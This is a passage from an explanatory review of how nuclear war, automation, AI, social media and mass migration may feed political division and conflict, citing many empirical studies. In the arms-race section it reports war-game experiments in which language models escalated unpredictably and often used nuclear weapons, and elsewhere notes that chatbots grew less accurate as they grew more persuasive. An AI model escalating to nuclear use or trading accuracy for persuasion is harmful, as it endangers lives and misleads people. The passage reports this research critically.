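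Physics doesn't seem to rule this out, but the timing would be very tight. The world stores about three-quarters of a year's food, so new production would have to start almost at once. Seaweed farms need boats and rope, and the tanks need electricity and factories, some of which the war would have destroyed. Poor countries might be unable to buy the new food without aid. Crops are another uncertainty, since nobody has calibrated the models for the dim light of a nuclear winter. Researchers at Pennsylvania State University and the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, a non-profit organisation that promotes resilient foods, are growing plants under such conditions to find out. (Jehn wrote his review with extensive help from the Alliance.)

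The estimates of 5.3 billion deaths and almost none therefore rest on opposite assumptions about how people would respond to the same cooling, and neither is a good forecast. Food trade seems unlikely to stop completely, because countries with surplus grain would still want oil, medicine and military protection. But governments quickly banned exports during much smaller shortages, so the level of cooperation that Rivers and colleagues assume seems too optimistic.

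### Limited nuclear use

A single nuclear explosion would not cause a nuclear winter. If it happened at a remote military base, it might kill few people directly, and most of the harm could come from how people reacted.

People would probably flee from cities that nobody had attacked. Evacuation can itself be deadly, as at Fukushima, where the prefecture recorded about one disaster-related death for every 90 people who had to move. If 10 million people left their homes in fear and died at a tenth of that rate, about 11,000 would die, which could be more than a small weapon would kill if used away from a city. Staying indoors for the first day or two is often safer than driving through fallout, so clear instructions from a trusted government could save many lives.

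The National Academies expect more panic, hoarding and medical shortages than during Covid-19, with people rushing to buy iodine and clean water. Governments might respond with lockdowns, travel bans and limits on civil liberties. The Academies also warn that one detonation could seriously strain the aid system that already supports displaced people elsewhere, so refugees from an unrelated war might be among the victims.

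Financial damage could spread around the world, although its size is very uncertain. Stoutland, Jaworek and Williams (2025) argue in *Global Nuclear Effects* that one weapon could disrupt markets, supply chains and digital networks far from the explosion. Jehn cites an estimate that losses spreading through the financial system after a nuclear war could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. That is less than 1% of the world's annual output, so this channel alone would not be a global catastrophe. In *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* (2026), from the US-based Nuclear Threat Initiative, Nick Ritchie argues more broadly that even a "limited" exchange could set off failures in food, water, power and finance together and overwhelm governments. His argument draws on research into other disasters, so it is better evidence of how such a cascade could happen than of how likely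 it is.

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and the largest indirect harm of a nuclear attack might come from ending that restraint. If a country gained from using a nuclear weapon, others might build their own or become more willing to use them. The horror of the event could also strengthen restraint. In a 2017 survey experiment by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, most Americans approved of a hypothetical nuclear strike on Iranian civilians that would save 20,000 American soldiers. This suggests that a leader who used such a weapon might not face much opposition at home.

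Escalation matters even if it is unlikely. Raising the chance of the largest war in Xia and colleagues' table by one percentage point would add 3.6 million expected deaths from the bombs alone, far more than one small weapon would kill. Nobody knows whether the real increase would be a tenth of a point or twenty points.

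## From technological disruption to political division and war

A new technology can contribute to political division or war even if it does little direct damage. Robots and artificial intelligence (AI) might do so by taking people's jobs, by changing what people read and hear about politics, or by making armies quicker to attack. Researchers have measured some of the links in each case, but nobody has traced the effects of a new technology all the way to a war.

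### Robots and the radical right

The best evidence that lost work changes politics comes from industrial robots, which spread through Western Europe's factories from the early 1990s. In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (2021), Anelli, Colantone and Stanig examined how people in 13 countries voted between 1999 and 2015. They estimated each person's exposure to robots from the jobs that similar people held before the robots came, how easily a machine could do those jobs, and how quickly the country was adopting robots. This measure captures people who never got the factory job they would once have had, as well as those who lost one. For example, a young man with little schooling in a car-making region is highly exposed even if he has only ever worked in a warehouse.

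The more exposed people were to automation, the more likely they were to support the radical right, even after the researchers allowed for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status, traditional values and globalisation. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019), in *We Were The Robots*, had already found a similar pattern in district election results from 14 countries. A recession could affect both robot purchases and votes, so they predicted each country's robot adoption from the pace in other countries, which local events could hardly influence.

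Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that each extra robot in the United States reduces employment in the surrounding area by about six workers. Carl Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen estimated in 2018 that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the presidency, if exposure to robots had not increased in the years before the 2016 election. Donald Trump won each of those states by less than one percentage point, so even a small effect on votes could have decided the result, as could many other small effects.

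The individual measure of exposure depends partly on age, gender and education, which affect how people vote for many reasons besides robots, and statistical controls may not fully separate these effects. The estimate could also be too low if losing work makes people more hostile to immigrants, for the same reason that controlling for poverty can hide part of climate's effect on war. Anelli and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants chose to lay off more immigrants when the reason was automation than when it was a general restructuring.

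It is less clear why the radical right benefits. Workers at risk from automation tend to want more redistribution, which should help the left, but left-wing parties did not gain from automation and the mainstream left may have lost votes. Stanig told PsyPost he suspects this is because trade unions, which used to connect factory workers to left-wing parties, have declined. He also stressed that automation is only one of many causes of the political change.

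These studies give stronger evidence that robots affect voting than that they increase polarisation. People exposed to robots were less satisfied with their government and with democracy, but that differs from disliking people who vote for another party. A larger radical-right party may well deepen such dislike, though the studies did not test this.

### AI and young workers

AI could affect office workers as robots affected factory workers, but the evidence so far is mixed. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses American payroll records up to June 2026 and finds no economy-wide loss of jobs. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI is about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of people their age in less exposed occupations. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022,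 employment has fallen by about 11% in the more exposed group and grown by about 10% in the less exposed one (0.89/1.10 is about 0.81, which gives the 19%). About half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations.

The gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them. When an earlier version of the study appeared in 2025, economists at Google blamed higher interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). That explanation now looks weaker, because the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, and there are good reasons not to attribute the whole gap to AI. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before AI was widely used, and national surveys show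 smaller gaps.

French data show a similar fall in hiring. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* cites a study by the Banque de France and the business school HEC Paris, which found that by March 2026 permanent hires of people aged 21–29 had fallen by 28% in the most exposed occupations since November 2022, and by 7.5% in the least exposed. The fall in the most exposed occupations amounts to about 75,000 hires a year. Not all of this fall can be attributed to AI, because these occupations would still have lost about 20,000 hires a year if hiring had fallen by only 7.5%, as it did in the least exposed.

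Young people in the exposed occupations also left permanent jobs 23% less often, so much of the fall in hiring may be due to employers having fewer leavers to replace. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues on the same research, reports no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. Young people looking for a first job can still be worse off when fewer people leave theirs.

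The evidence that AI is reducing employment is weaker in Canada. A Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a broader cause (Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, 2026). The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people have had more trouble finding work in highly exposed occupations, but it measured the change from 2019, three years before ChatGPT.

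Nobody appears to have measured whether jobs lost to AI have changed how people vote. The robot studies are an uncertain guide, because the occupations most exposed to AI in France include translators, journalists and economic analysts, who differ from factory workers in their politics and education. Knowing about the threat may not be enough to change people's politics, since telling Americans about automation hardly changed their policy preferences in survey experiments that Baobao Zhang reported in 2019.

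New technology also benefits some voters. Aina Gallego, Thomas Kurer and Nikolas Schöll followed British workers between 1997 and 2017 and found that digital technology benefited those with middle and high levels of education. These workers became more likely to vote and to support the governing party, which probably made politics more stable. Colantone told Bocconi University that automation is in one respect more hopeful than import competition, because the firms that adopt robots are successful and produce wealth that governments could redistribute.

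AI may already be producing some of these gains. Genre and Parpais (2026) report that 31% of French firms using generative AI had seen productivity improve. In a separate survey of euro area firms, Banque de France (2026) finds that manufacturing and service firms that use AI more intensively tend to expect faster employment growth. Successful firms may be more likely to adopt AI, so this doesn't show that AI creates jobs. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that existing studies can't determine AI's total effect on jobs.

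### Social media and mutual dislike

Social media and affective polarisation have both grown in the United States, but experiments that change what people see online often find no effect on how much they dislike the other party. During the 2020 election, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave thousands of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of an algorithmic one. After three months, the change had no measurable effect on their political opinions or their feelings about the other party. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues reduced the posts that Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third, and also found no measurable effect on polarisation.

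These null results come from large experiments, but they have limits. Meta, which owns both platforms, was taking emergency measures against misinformation at the time, so the ordinary algorithm might have done more harm. The experiments also lasted only three months, while people use social media for years. And changing one user's feed does not change the feeds of other people, including the journalists and politicians who may respond to what spreads online.

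A more targeted change did have an effect. During the 2024 campaign, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to re-rank the feeds of about 1,250 people on X. They moved posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour either up or down. After ten days, feelings towards the other party had shifted by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, becoming warmer when these posts were moved down and colder when they were moved up. The result suggests that hostile posts matter more than whether a feed is ranked by an algorithm or shown in chronological order, although nobody knows whether the effect would last or grow.

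Policy opinions and dislike of the other side can also respond differently to social media. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Their views on policy became less polarised, but their feelings about the other party did not change significantly. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, Nejla Asimovic and colleagues found that people who left Facebook thought worse of other ethnic groups, mainly where they rarely met members of those groups offline. Facebook may have been one of the few places where these people came across members of other groups.

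### AI persuasion and influence campaigns

Conversations with AI can change people's political opinions. Before the 2024 American election, Hause Lin and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the candidates. The version that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters towards her by 3.9 points on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect of a television advertisement. In experiments with almost 77,000 people in Britain, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Current models are more capable than those in either study, so they may be more persuasive too.

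Persuasion by chatbots doesn't necessarily increase polarisation. A chatbot that makes Trump supporters like Harris more brings the two camps closer together, though one that flatters each user's existing views could drive them apart. The experiments also paid people to talk to the chatbot. If only 1% of voters did so of their own accord, an effect of 3.9 points would shift the average across all voters by about 0.04 points.

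Many influence campaigns also struggle to reach people, which is their main weakness. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), from The Record, summarises an OpenAI report published in October 2026. By OpenAI's account, Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they worked for. The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough that officials had to deny them. Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed or republished nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. Their AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little attention.

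OpenAI can see how people use its models more easily than it can see what readers believe. An official denial suggests that a claim reached a large or important audience, but not that it changed anyone's mind. The campaigns OpenAI detects may also be the clumsier ones, and operators can use downloadable models that no company monitors.

Russia's Twitter campaign before the 2016 US election allows a better test. Gregory Eady and colleagues linked Americans' survey answers to what they saw on Twitter. They found that 1% of users, mostly strong Republicans, accounted for about 70% of exposure to posts from Russian accounts. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. AI makes such posts cheaper to produce and better written, but that alone doesn't make their audience easier to persuade.

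AI models can also reduce division. Thomas Costello and colleagues found that discussing a conspiracy theory with an AI model reduced believers' belief in it by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues trained a model to draft statements that groups of British people could agree on. Participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators, and their groups were less divided afterwards. Both studies took place in small, voluntary settings, as did the experiments that show AI to be dangerously persuasive.

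Researchers have measured the short-run effects of social media feeds and chatbots on opinion fairly well. The claim that AI-generated content has made any society much more polarised is still conjecture. The claim that this polarisation has brought a society closer to war is even more speculative, because it also assumes that polarisation leads to violence.

### Arms races and the temptation to strike first

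New weapons can lead to war without any change in public opinion. If one country builds an AI-guided drone fleet, its rival may build one too, and each may then see the other's fleet as proof of hostile plans. In 1979 Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes preceded by an arms race, but only 3 of the other 71.

That difference is much too large to take at face value. Wallace counted each pair of countries separately, so the two world wars appear many times. Paul Diehl combined such cases and measured arms races differently, and the link largely disappeared. Susan Sample later found that rapid military build-ups on both sides did make war more likely, but mainly before 1945. Countries also arm because they expect a war, which would produce the same pattern even if the weapons did not make war more likely.

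Weapons that give an advantage to whoever attacks first can make war more likely. As an invented example, suppose a government rates the harm it would suffer from a surprise attack at 100, from a war it starts itself at 60, and from peace at zero. Attacking makes sense only if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 60%. If AI became good at finding hidden missile launchers, a first strike would destroy most of them, and the harm from starting the war would fall to, say, 20. Attacking would then make sense at any chance above 20%. The rival can do the same calculation, which gives each side more reason to fear the other. This feedback loop is sound in theory, but nobody has shown that AI has made hidden nuclear forces easy to find.

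Faster decisions would leave less time to discover mistakes. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles. An automated system, or a human who had learned to trust the warning system, might have treated the warning as real.

Some experiments test whether people and AI systems would show such caution. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 people in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People who knew a little about AI tended to trust it too much, while those who knew more were better calibrated. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models run imaginary countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, often through arms races, and in rare cases used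 nuclear weapons. In early 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London put newer models in charge of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 20 of 21 games.

These results are a good reason not to let a language model control weapons, but they are weak evidence about how likely war is. The models faced no real consequences, their behaviour can depend heavily on their instructions, and human leaders would normally make the final decision.

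### AI targeting in the Iran war

The 2026 war on Iran is a real case of faster military decisions. American forces used Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers choose targets. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. If ten teams had checked the targets in parallel without a break, each team would have had about 14 minutes per target. Officers may have approved many of the targets before the war, which would have given them more time.

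One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, according to Newsweek. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reports.

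The possible causes of mistaken strikes are hard to separate. Militaries bombed the wrong buildings because of old maps long before they used AI to plan strikes, as when American aircraft hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. But speed can make such an error more dangerous by leaving less time to notice it. To find out whether AI made these errors more frequent, investigators would need to compare the error rate of strikes planned with AI to that of similar strikes planned without it. More strikes could kill more civilians even if the error rate fell. If the rate halved while the number of strikes tripled, there would be 50% more errors.

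There is better evidence that bombing leads to further violence, some of it from an early case of computer-assisted targeting. During the Vietnam War, the United States used an algorithm to turn the answers to 169 questions about each hamlet into a security score, which influenced where it bombed. Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin compared hamlets just above and just below the thresholds at which the algorithm rounded the score. These hamlets were almost identical, but those rounded down were bombed more. The bombing increased communist military and political activity and weakened local government, the opposite of what the Americans intended. This is strong evidence that bombing led to further violence in one war, but it does not show that strikes in Iran will have the same result.

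Better information can also prevent wars and arms races. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961, photographs from the first spy satellites showed that the Soviets had only a handful, which weakened the case for an even larger American build-up. AI could similarly help inspectors check compliance with arms control agreements. More accurate weapons could also spare civilians if armies used them to strike more carefully rather than more often.

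Technology can also remove some of the reasons for fighting. The potato, which came to Europe and its neighbours from the Americas, produces far more calories per hectare than older crops. Murat Iyigun, Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian found that between 1400 and 1900, regions well suited to growing potatoes had a lasting fall in conflict compared with other regions. If AI produced a similar gain in farming or energy, it might do more to prevent war than any change in military technology, provided the benefits reached the poor regions where most wars now occur.

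## From mass migration to polarisation

Anti-immigration parties seem to gain votes when robots take people's jobs. Immigration can also win them votes, though less reliably than many politicians assume. In the best natural experiments, it usually changes their vote share by a few percentage points, and whether the share rises or falls depends largely on whether residents get to know the newcomers. There is less evidence that migration polarises whole societies.

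### Four explanations

Residents may fear that newcomers will take jobs, claim benefits or crowd schools and clinics. They may also fear for their country's religion, language and customs. Both fears fit group threat theory, which sociologists developed in the 1950s and 1960s. It predicts that people will turn against another group when that group seems to threaten their own group's position.

Contact theory predicts that migration can reduce prejudice in some circumstances. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1954 that people become less prejudiced when they meet members of another group as equals, cooperate with them and have the support of the authorities, but that just seeing them in the street is not enough.

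Politicians and journalists also affect how people react to migration, because they influence how much attention it gets and what people think it means. Equitable Growth's *Understanding the role of immigration and economic factors in boosting support* (2025) distinguishes the events that prompt a political reaction from the frameworks people use to interpret them. The same number of arrivals could therefore have different effects in two countries.

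| Explanation | Who should react most | Where | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic competition | Workers with similar skills, taxpayers, users of crowded services | Where newcomers work or claim benefits | As long as they compete |
| Cultural threat | People attached to national traditions, rich or poor | Where newcomers are culturally distant | As long as the culture seems at risk |
| Contact | People who befriend or work with newcomers, who become less hostile | Very close to where newcomers live | Increasingly, as people get to know each other |
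| Politicians and media | Their supporters and audiences | Anywhere, even without newcomers | While the subject is prominent |

All four can operate at once, so the most useful cases are those in which they predict different things.

### Brief exposure on the Greek islands

Refugees try to go where they expect a welcome, so comparing towns that have many refugees with towns that have few is misleading. In the Aegean in 2015, however, the number of boats that reached an island depended mainly on its distance from Turkey. Lesvos, with about 80,000 residents, received more than 200,000 asylum seekers between May and September. Lemnos, a similar island a few miles further from the Turkish coast, received none.

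Greece held elections in January and September 2015. Dinas, Matakos and colleagues, in *Waking Up the Golden Dawn*, estimate that the arrivals raised the vote for Golden Dawn, a neo-fascist party, by 2 percentage points on the exposed islands. That is a large increase for a party that averaged 4.5% of the vote, but a small share of all voters. Before 2015, support for the party had moved in parallel on exposed and unexposed islands. Support hardly changed among people who were registered to vote on the exposed islands but lived on the mainland, which suggests that being on the islands mattered.

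The hostility persisted almost a year after the arrivals had nearly stopped, when Hangartner, Dinas and colleagues (2019) surveyed 2,070 islanders in early 2017 for *Does Exposure to the Refugee Crisis Make Natives More Hostile?* Exposure had increased hostility to asylum seekers by about a quarter of a standard deviation. It had raised support for granting fewer people asylum by about as much as the difference in average opinion between Norway and Hungary. Residents of exposed islands were also 14 percentage points less likely to promise the UN refugee agency part of a possible €100 raffle prize. Some of the hostility extended to Greece's Muslim minority, which has lived there for centuries.

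Economic competition and cultural change explain the hostility poorly, because most of the refugees left within about a day and never looked for work or housing on the islands. People who earned their living from tourism did not react consistently differently from others. Hangartner and colleagues blame the chaos, in which rubbish piled up, there were too few toilets and doctors, and the authorities had plainly lost control. This explanation fits the fact that hostility was greatest near the ports and camps. But they reached it mostly by ruling out alternatives, and they had no island for comparison where a similar number of refugees arrived in an orderly way.

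Something similar happened in Hungary. *No Country for Asylum Seekers?* uses news reports to identify the settlements that refugees travelled through in 2015. These settlements voted more heavily against refugees in a 2016 referendum, and the effect faded quickly with distance. The far-right opposition later gained votes there from the governing party, even though that party also fiercely opposed immigration.

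### Lasting contact in Austria and Denmark

Hundreds of thousands of people crossed Austria in 2015 on their way to Germany, and by September 42% of municipalities in the state of Upper Austria were housing asylum seekers. Steinmayr (2021), in *Contact versus Exposure*, estimates that refugees passing through raised the far-right vote by about 1.5 percentage points in border municipalities, but that hosting asylum seekers reduced it by about 4 points.

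Friendlier municipalities may have been more willing to host refugees. To account for this, Steinmayr (2017), in *Did the Refugee Crisis Contribute to the Recent Rise of Far-Right Parties*, uses the fact that some municipalities happened to have large buildings, such as student residences or homes for the elderly, when the authorities needed beds quickly. Having such a building made hosting much more likely but should not otherwise have changed how people voted. Many host municipalities also held welcome events and introduced the refugees in the local paper, so the 4-point fall is the combined effect of hosting and these efforts to bring people together.

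Hosting asylum seekers without that effort may have the opposite effect, even in Austria. The Loop's *Backlash against asylum seekers in Austria* reports that housing asylum seekers was associated with a 10% rise in local voters' willingness to back the radical-right Freedom Party. Residents in those areas had little substantial contact with the asylum seekers, and the party campaigned especially hard there.

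Denmark comes closest to a true experiment. From 1986 to 1998 the government spread refugees across all 275 municipalities roughly in proportion to population, and the municipalities could not choose how many they got or when. *Refugee Migration and Electoral Outcomes* (Dustmann, Vasiljeva and Damm, 2019) finds that in all but the largest 5% of municipalities, a one-point rise in refugees' share of the population increased anti-immigration parties' vote share by 1.34 percentage points in parliamentary elections and 2.32 in municipal ones. Those parties averaged only 7.6% and 5.6% of the vote, respectively. In the largest municipalities the effect was zero or slightly negative.

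The reaction was stronger where more residents were affluent, which does not suggest a fear of losing low-paid jobs. It was also stronger where more of the existing immigrants depended on welfare, so taxpayers may have worried about the cost. City dwellers were more likely to have immigrants as friends or colleagues, while people elsewhere were more likely to live near refugees they did not know. Anti-immigration parties also took account of where refugees had gone when they chose which municipal elections to contest, so part of the municipal effect may come from voters having a new party to vote for.

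Brief exposure and lasting contact can thus have opposite effects. Brief exposure gives people something to fear and no chance to learn that the fear is misplaced. Lasting contact gives them that chance, but it reaches few people. Suppose 500 of a town's 10,000 voters get to know refugees and become 20 percentage points less likely to vote for the far right, while the other 9,500 only hear about them and become 2 points more likely to do so. A researcher who studied only the streets around the refugee centre would find a large fall in far-right support, even though support rose by 0.9 points across the whole town.

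### Average effects and national effects

Adema (2025), in *Expected Asylum Seekers and Far-Right Voting*, reviews recent work and concludes that studies of whole regions tend to find that immigration increases support for the far right, whereas studies of very small areas mostly find that hosting asylum seekers reduces it. Alesina and Tabellini (2024), in *The Political Effects of Immigration*, conclude that immigration often causes a backlash, but not always.

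Immigration may have almost no average effect on the far-right vote. In 2021, Cools, Finseraas and Rogeberg combined estimates from 20 studies. By Adema's account, they found that a one-percentage-point rise in the immigrant share added about 0.4 percentage points to the far-right vote, but that the effect became negligible once they allowed for researchers' tendency to report striking results. The same tendency inflated early estimates of climate's effect on conflict. The effects also differed greatly between places, so a forecaster who applied the average everywhere could get even the direction of the effect wrong in a particular place.

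These studies also miss anything that affects every place in a country equally, such as television coverage, because they compare places within the country. In Upper Austria, the Freedom Party doubled its vote share to over 30% in 2015. If the municipalities were similar in size, a 4-point fall in 42% of them would have lowered the statewide result by less than 2 points, while the party's share rose by about 15. Steinmayr attributes most of the rise to the prominence of the refugee crisis in the media and politics. The party's poll ratings did rise along with the number of asylum applications, but many other things could have changed at the same time.

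The prospect of asylum seekers arriving can be enough to change votes. In October 2023 the lower house of the Dutch parliament passed the Dispersal Act, which obliged every municipality to house asylum seekers, and an election followed six weeks later. Adema finds that between 2021 and 2025 the far-right vote rose by about 0.6 percentage points more in municipalities that now expected to house asylum seekers than in those that already did. Most of the difference appeared in the 2023 election, before anyone had arrived under the law and so before contact with them could have reduced hostility.

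### Votes, hostility and polarisation

An anti-immigration party can gain votes even if people have not become more hostile to immigrants. Voters who were already hostile may have only now decided that the issue matters, or the party may have put up a candidate for the first time.

Hostility can also rise without polarisation. On the exposed Greek islands, it rose by similar amounts among left-wing and right-wing voters, so the gap between them hardly changed. Conversely, if half of a country becomes more welcoming to refugees and the other half becomes more hostile, the country becomes more divided, though average hostility may stay the same.

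The most direct evidence on polarisation comes from the United States. Matzat, Dreher and colleagues (2026) studied immigration into American counties between 1992 and 2016 in *From Moderates to Extremes*. In counties with larger inflows, donors gave more to ideologically extreme candidates for the House of Representatives, and the winners were further from the centre. Moderate Democrats lost more primaries and conservative Republicans won more. The move to the right was strongest among people in occupations with many immigrants but little personal contact with them. An earlier version, *Immigration, Political Ideologies, and the Polarization of American Politics* (2020), reports that the effects fade over time.

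This evidence covers donors and politicians, who are not typical voters, and it concerns ideological polarisation rather than mutual dislike, or affective polarisation. *Beyond Observational Relationships* (Gidron, Horne and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in ten countries in which policy disagreements made people more hostile to supporters of other parties. Disagreement over immigration had an especially strong effect on people on the right. Migration therefore plausibly increases affective polarisation once parties take opposite sides on it, but neither study shows that a sudden arrival of refugees has made a country's voters dislike one another more.

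### Ukrainians in Poland

More than a million Ukrainians, mostly women and children, took refuge in Poland after Russia's invasion in February 2022. They could work and claim benefits immediately, and their language and culture were similar to those of Poles. Around nine in ten Poles supported taking them in.

That support has since collapsed. In July 2026 the Polish pollster CBOS found a majority against accepting Ukrainian refugees for the first time, according to Wirtualna Polska's *Pierwszy taki sondaż. Większość Polaków nie chce przyjmować Ukraińców* (2026). The Ukrainian news agency УНН's *В Польше впервые большинство граждан выступило против приема украинских беженцев* (2026) puts opposition at 52% and support at 42%, down from 94% in 2022. Poland hosted roughly a million refugees for most of that period, so new arrivals can't be the main reason. More likely causes are weariness with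 the war, arguments over benefits and the efforts of politicians. The far-right party Konfederacja made opposition to aid for Ukrainians central to its 2023 campaign, and in August 2025 President Karol Nawrocki vetoed an extension of support because he wanted to limit child benefit to Ukrainians who work.

Researchers disagree about whether living near refugees made Poles more or less receptive to the campaign against them. Dariia Mykhailyshyna and David Zuchowski estimate in *Migration Shocks and Voting* (FREE Policy Briefs, 2026) that a one-percentage-point rise in the local share of refugees cut the far-right vote in 2023 by 1.1–1.9 percentage points. They think voters who had seen refugees settle in were less willing to believe the campaign. For the same election, Clifton-Sprigg, Homburg and Vujić find in *Refugee Exposure and Political Backlash* (2025) that every 1,000 refugees in a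 county raised the far-right vote by 0.12 points and the vote for the governing right-wing party by 0.11. In western Poland both the far right and the left gained, which is closer to polarisation than to a simple move to the right.

In a county of 100,000 people, 1,000 refugees are a one-percentage-point increase, so the two estimates for the far right differ in size as well as direction. Both teams had to use factors unrelated to local politics to predict where refugees would settle. Mykhailyshyna and Zuchowski used three, including distance to the Ukrainian border, and got similar results with each. Clifton-Sprigg and colleagues used past Ukrainian settlement, and found that distance to the border barely predicted where refugees went once they allowed for other differences between counties. That weakens the results Mykhailyshyna and Zuchowski got using distance, but not those from their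 other two factors. The direction of the local effect in Poland is still uncertain.

### Host countries outside the rich world

Most research on this subject comes from rich countries, but low- and middle-income countries hosted 73% of refugees at the end of 2024, according to the UN refugee agency.

Turkey took in about 3.7 million Syrians at the peak. In a 2017 survey by Istanbul Bilgi University, 86% of respondents wanted them to go home after the war, including large majorities of the main parties' supporters. Onur Altındağ and Neeraj Kaushal found that supporters of the governing party were much more sympathetic to refugees than its opponents were, but that the arrivals had reduced the party's vote only slightly. In 2023 the opposition's presidential candidate, Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu, lost the run-off after promising during that campaign to send the Syrians back. Widespread hostility to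 refugees therefore doesn't necessarily decide elections, even in a country already deeply polarised over other issues.

In a 2017 survey in Lebanon, where roughly one resident in five was a Syrian refugee at the peak, Faten Ghosn, Alex Braithwaite and Tiffany Chu found that people who had contact with Syrians were more willing to host them. This may be because friendlier people sought more contact. In neighbouring Jordan, Ala Alrababa'h and colleagues found that people more exposed to the economic costs of hosting Syrians were no more hostile to them. This matches evidence from Europe that economic self-interest is not the main source of hostility.

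Sandra Rozo and Juan Vargas found that the arrival of Venezuelans in Colombia moved votes from the left to the right, while the arrival of Colombians displaced by the country's internal conflict did not. Both groups need jobs and services, so competition alone can't explain the difference. Hostility to foreigners may not explain it either, because the Venezuelans were fleeing a socialist government and their arrival could have served as a warning against the left. The shift was not large enough to stop Colombia from electing its first left-wing president in 2022, when about 2.5 million Venezuelans lived there.

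### Pace, dispersal, work and control

Slower arrivals probably provoke less hostility, since Adema cites several studies in which how fast a minority grows matters more than its size. Politics seems to affect this too, as Daniel Hopkins found in 2010 that Americans in fast-changing communities became more hostile mainly when immigration was prominent in the national news. The evidence that people get used to immigrants is mixed. In Denmark the reaction was stronger in small municipalities that already had more immigrants, but in the Netherlands the Dispersal Act had a weaker effect where more non-Western immigrants lived.

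Dispersal alone has a poor record. It would have relieved Lesvos, but the Danish policy increased anti-immigration voting in most municipalities, and the Dutch law increased it before many people had been dispersed. Spreading refugees across small towns also places many of them where residents are least likely to have immigrant friends or colleagues. The Austrian results suggest that dispersal works better when someone organises contact between refugees and residents. However, in a 2017 study of 15 European countries, Kirk Bansak, Jens Hainmueller and Dominik Hangartner found that most people preferred allocating asylum seekers in proportion to each country's capacity, though fewer did when told that their own country would have to take more.

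The right to work helps refugees support themselves. Moritz Marbach and colleagues found that refugees in Germany who had to wait an extra seven months before they could work were about 20 percentage points less likely to have a job five years later. Working refugees cost taxpayers less and meet more colleagues, so hostility should fall, but there is little direct evidence that it does. Letting refugees work doesn't seem to take many jobs from residents. Dany Bahar, Ana María Ibáñez and Sandra Rozo found that giving work permits to almost half a million Venezuelans had a negligible effect on Colombian workers. Uganda lets refugees work and move freely, and shares some of the aid with local people. Yang-Yang Zhou, Guy Grossman and Shuning Ge found that Ugandans near refugee settlements gained better access to schools, clinics and roads and did not become more hostile. The shared aid may matter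 as much as the right to work. In an experiment in Kampala, Travis Baseler and colleagues gave residents cash and told some of them that it came from a programme for refugees. Those who were told became more supportive of hosting refugees, and the effect lasted at least two years. Work permits alone may not be enough, because opinion in Poland turned against Ukrainians even though most of those of working age had jobs.

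Perceived control could explain why disorder on the Greek islands did lasting political damage, and why Dutch voters reacted to a law that let a minister overrule their council. Neither case isolates the effect of perceived control, because the islands also had huge numbers of arrivals and the Dutch law also changed how many asylum seekers people expected. Harsher policy doesn't always reassure voters, either. Matt Grossmann, on Niskanen Center's *The two sides of immigration backlash*, notes that Americans were upset by the rise in illegal border crossings under Joe Biden but had also reacted against Donald Trump's earlier crackdowns.

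## Mass migration and war as causes of each other

Wars cause most of the world's forced migration. Migration can also help cause wars, but it rarely does, and its average effect on war seems close to zero. If so, the feedback loop between them is weak no matter how many people each war displaces, because the loop's strength is the product of the two effects.

### How many people flee, and how far they go

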